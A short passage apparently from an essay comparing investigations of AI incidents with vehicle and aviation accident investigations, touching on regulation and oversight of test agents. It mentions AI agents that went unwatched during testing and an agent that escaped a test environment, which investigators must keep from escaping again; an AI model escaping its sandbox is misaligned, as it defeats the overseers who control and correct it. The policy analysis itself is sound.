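The vehicle cases mostly concern products in public use. These AI incidents happened during testing, before any customer could complain, and OpenAI's mainly involved a model that was never for sale. Uber's test car in Tempe is a closer comparison than a Tesla or a 737 MAX, but that car had an operator who was supposed to stop it. Nobody was watching each agent individually, so OpenAI cannot blame an inattentive operator.

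Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a regulator to approve a frontier model in advance, as the FAA must approve an airliner, so AI investigators, like NHTSA's, examine products that no regulator had to approve. Reproducing a failure can also be dangerous in a way that a crash test on a closed track is not. Investigators who rerun an agent that has escaped from one test environment have to be sure that it cannot escape from theirs.
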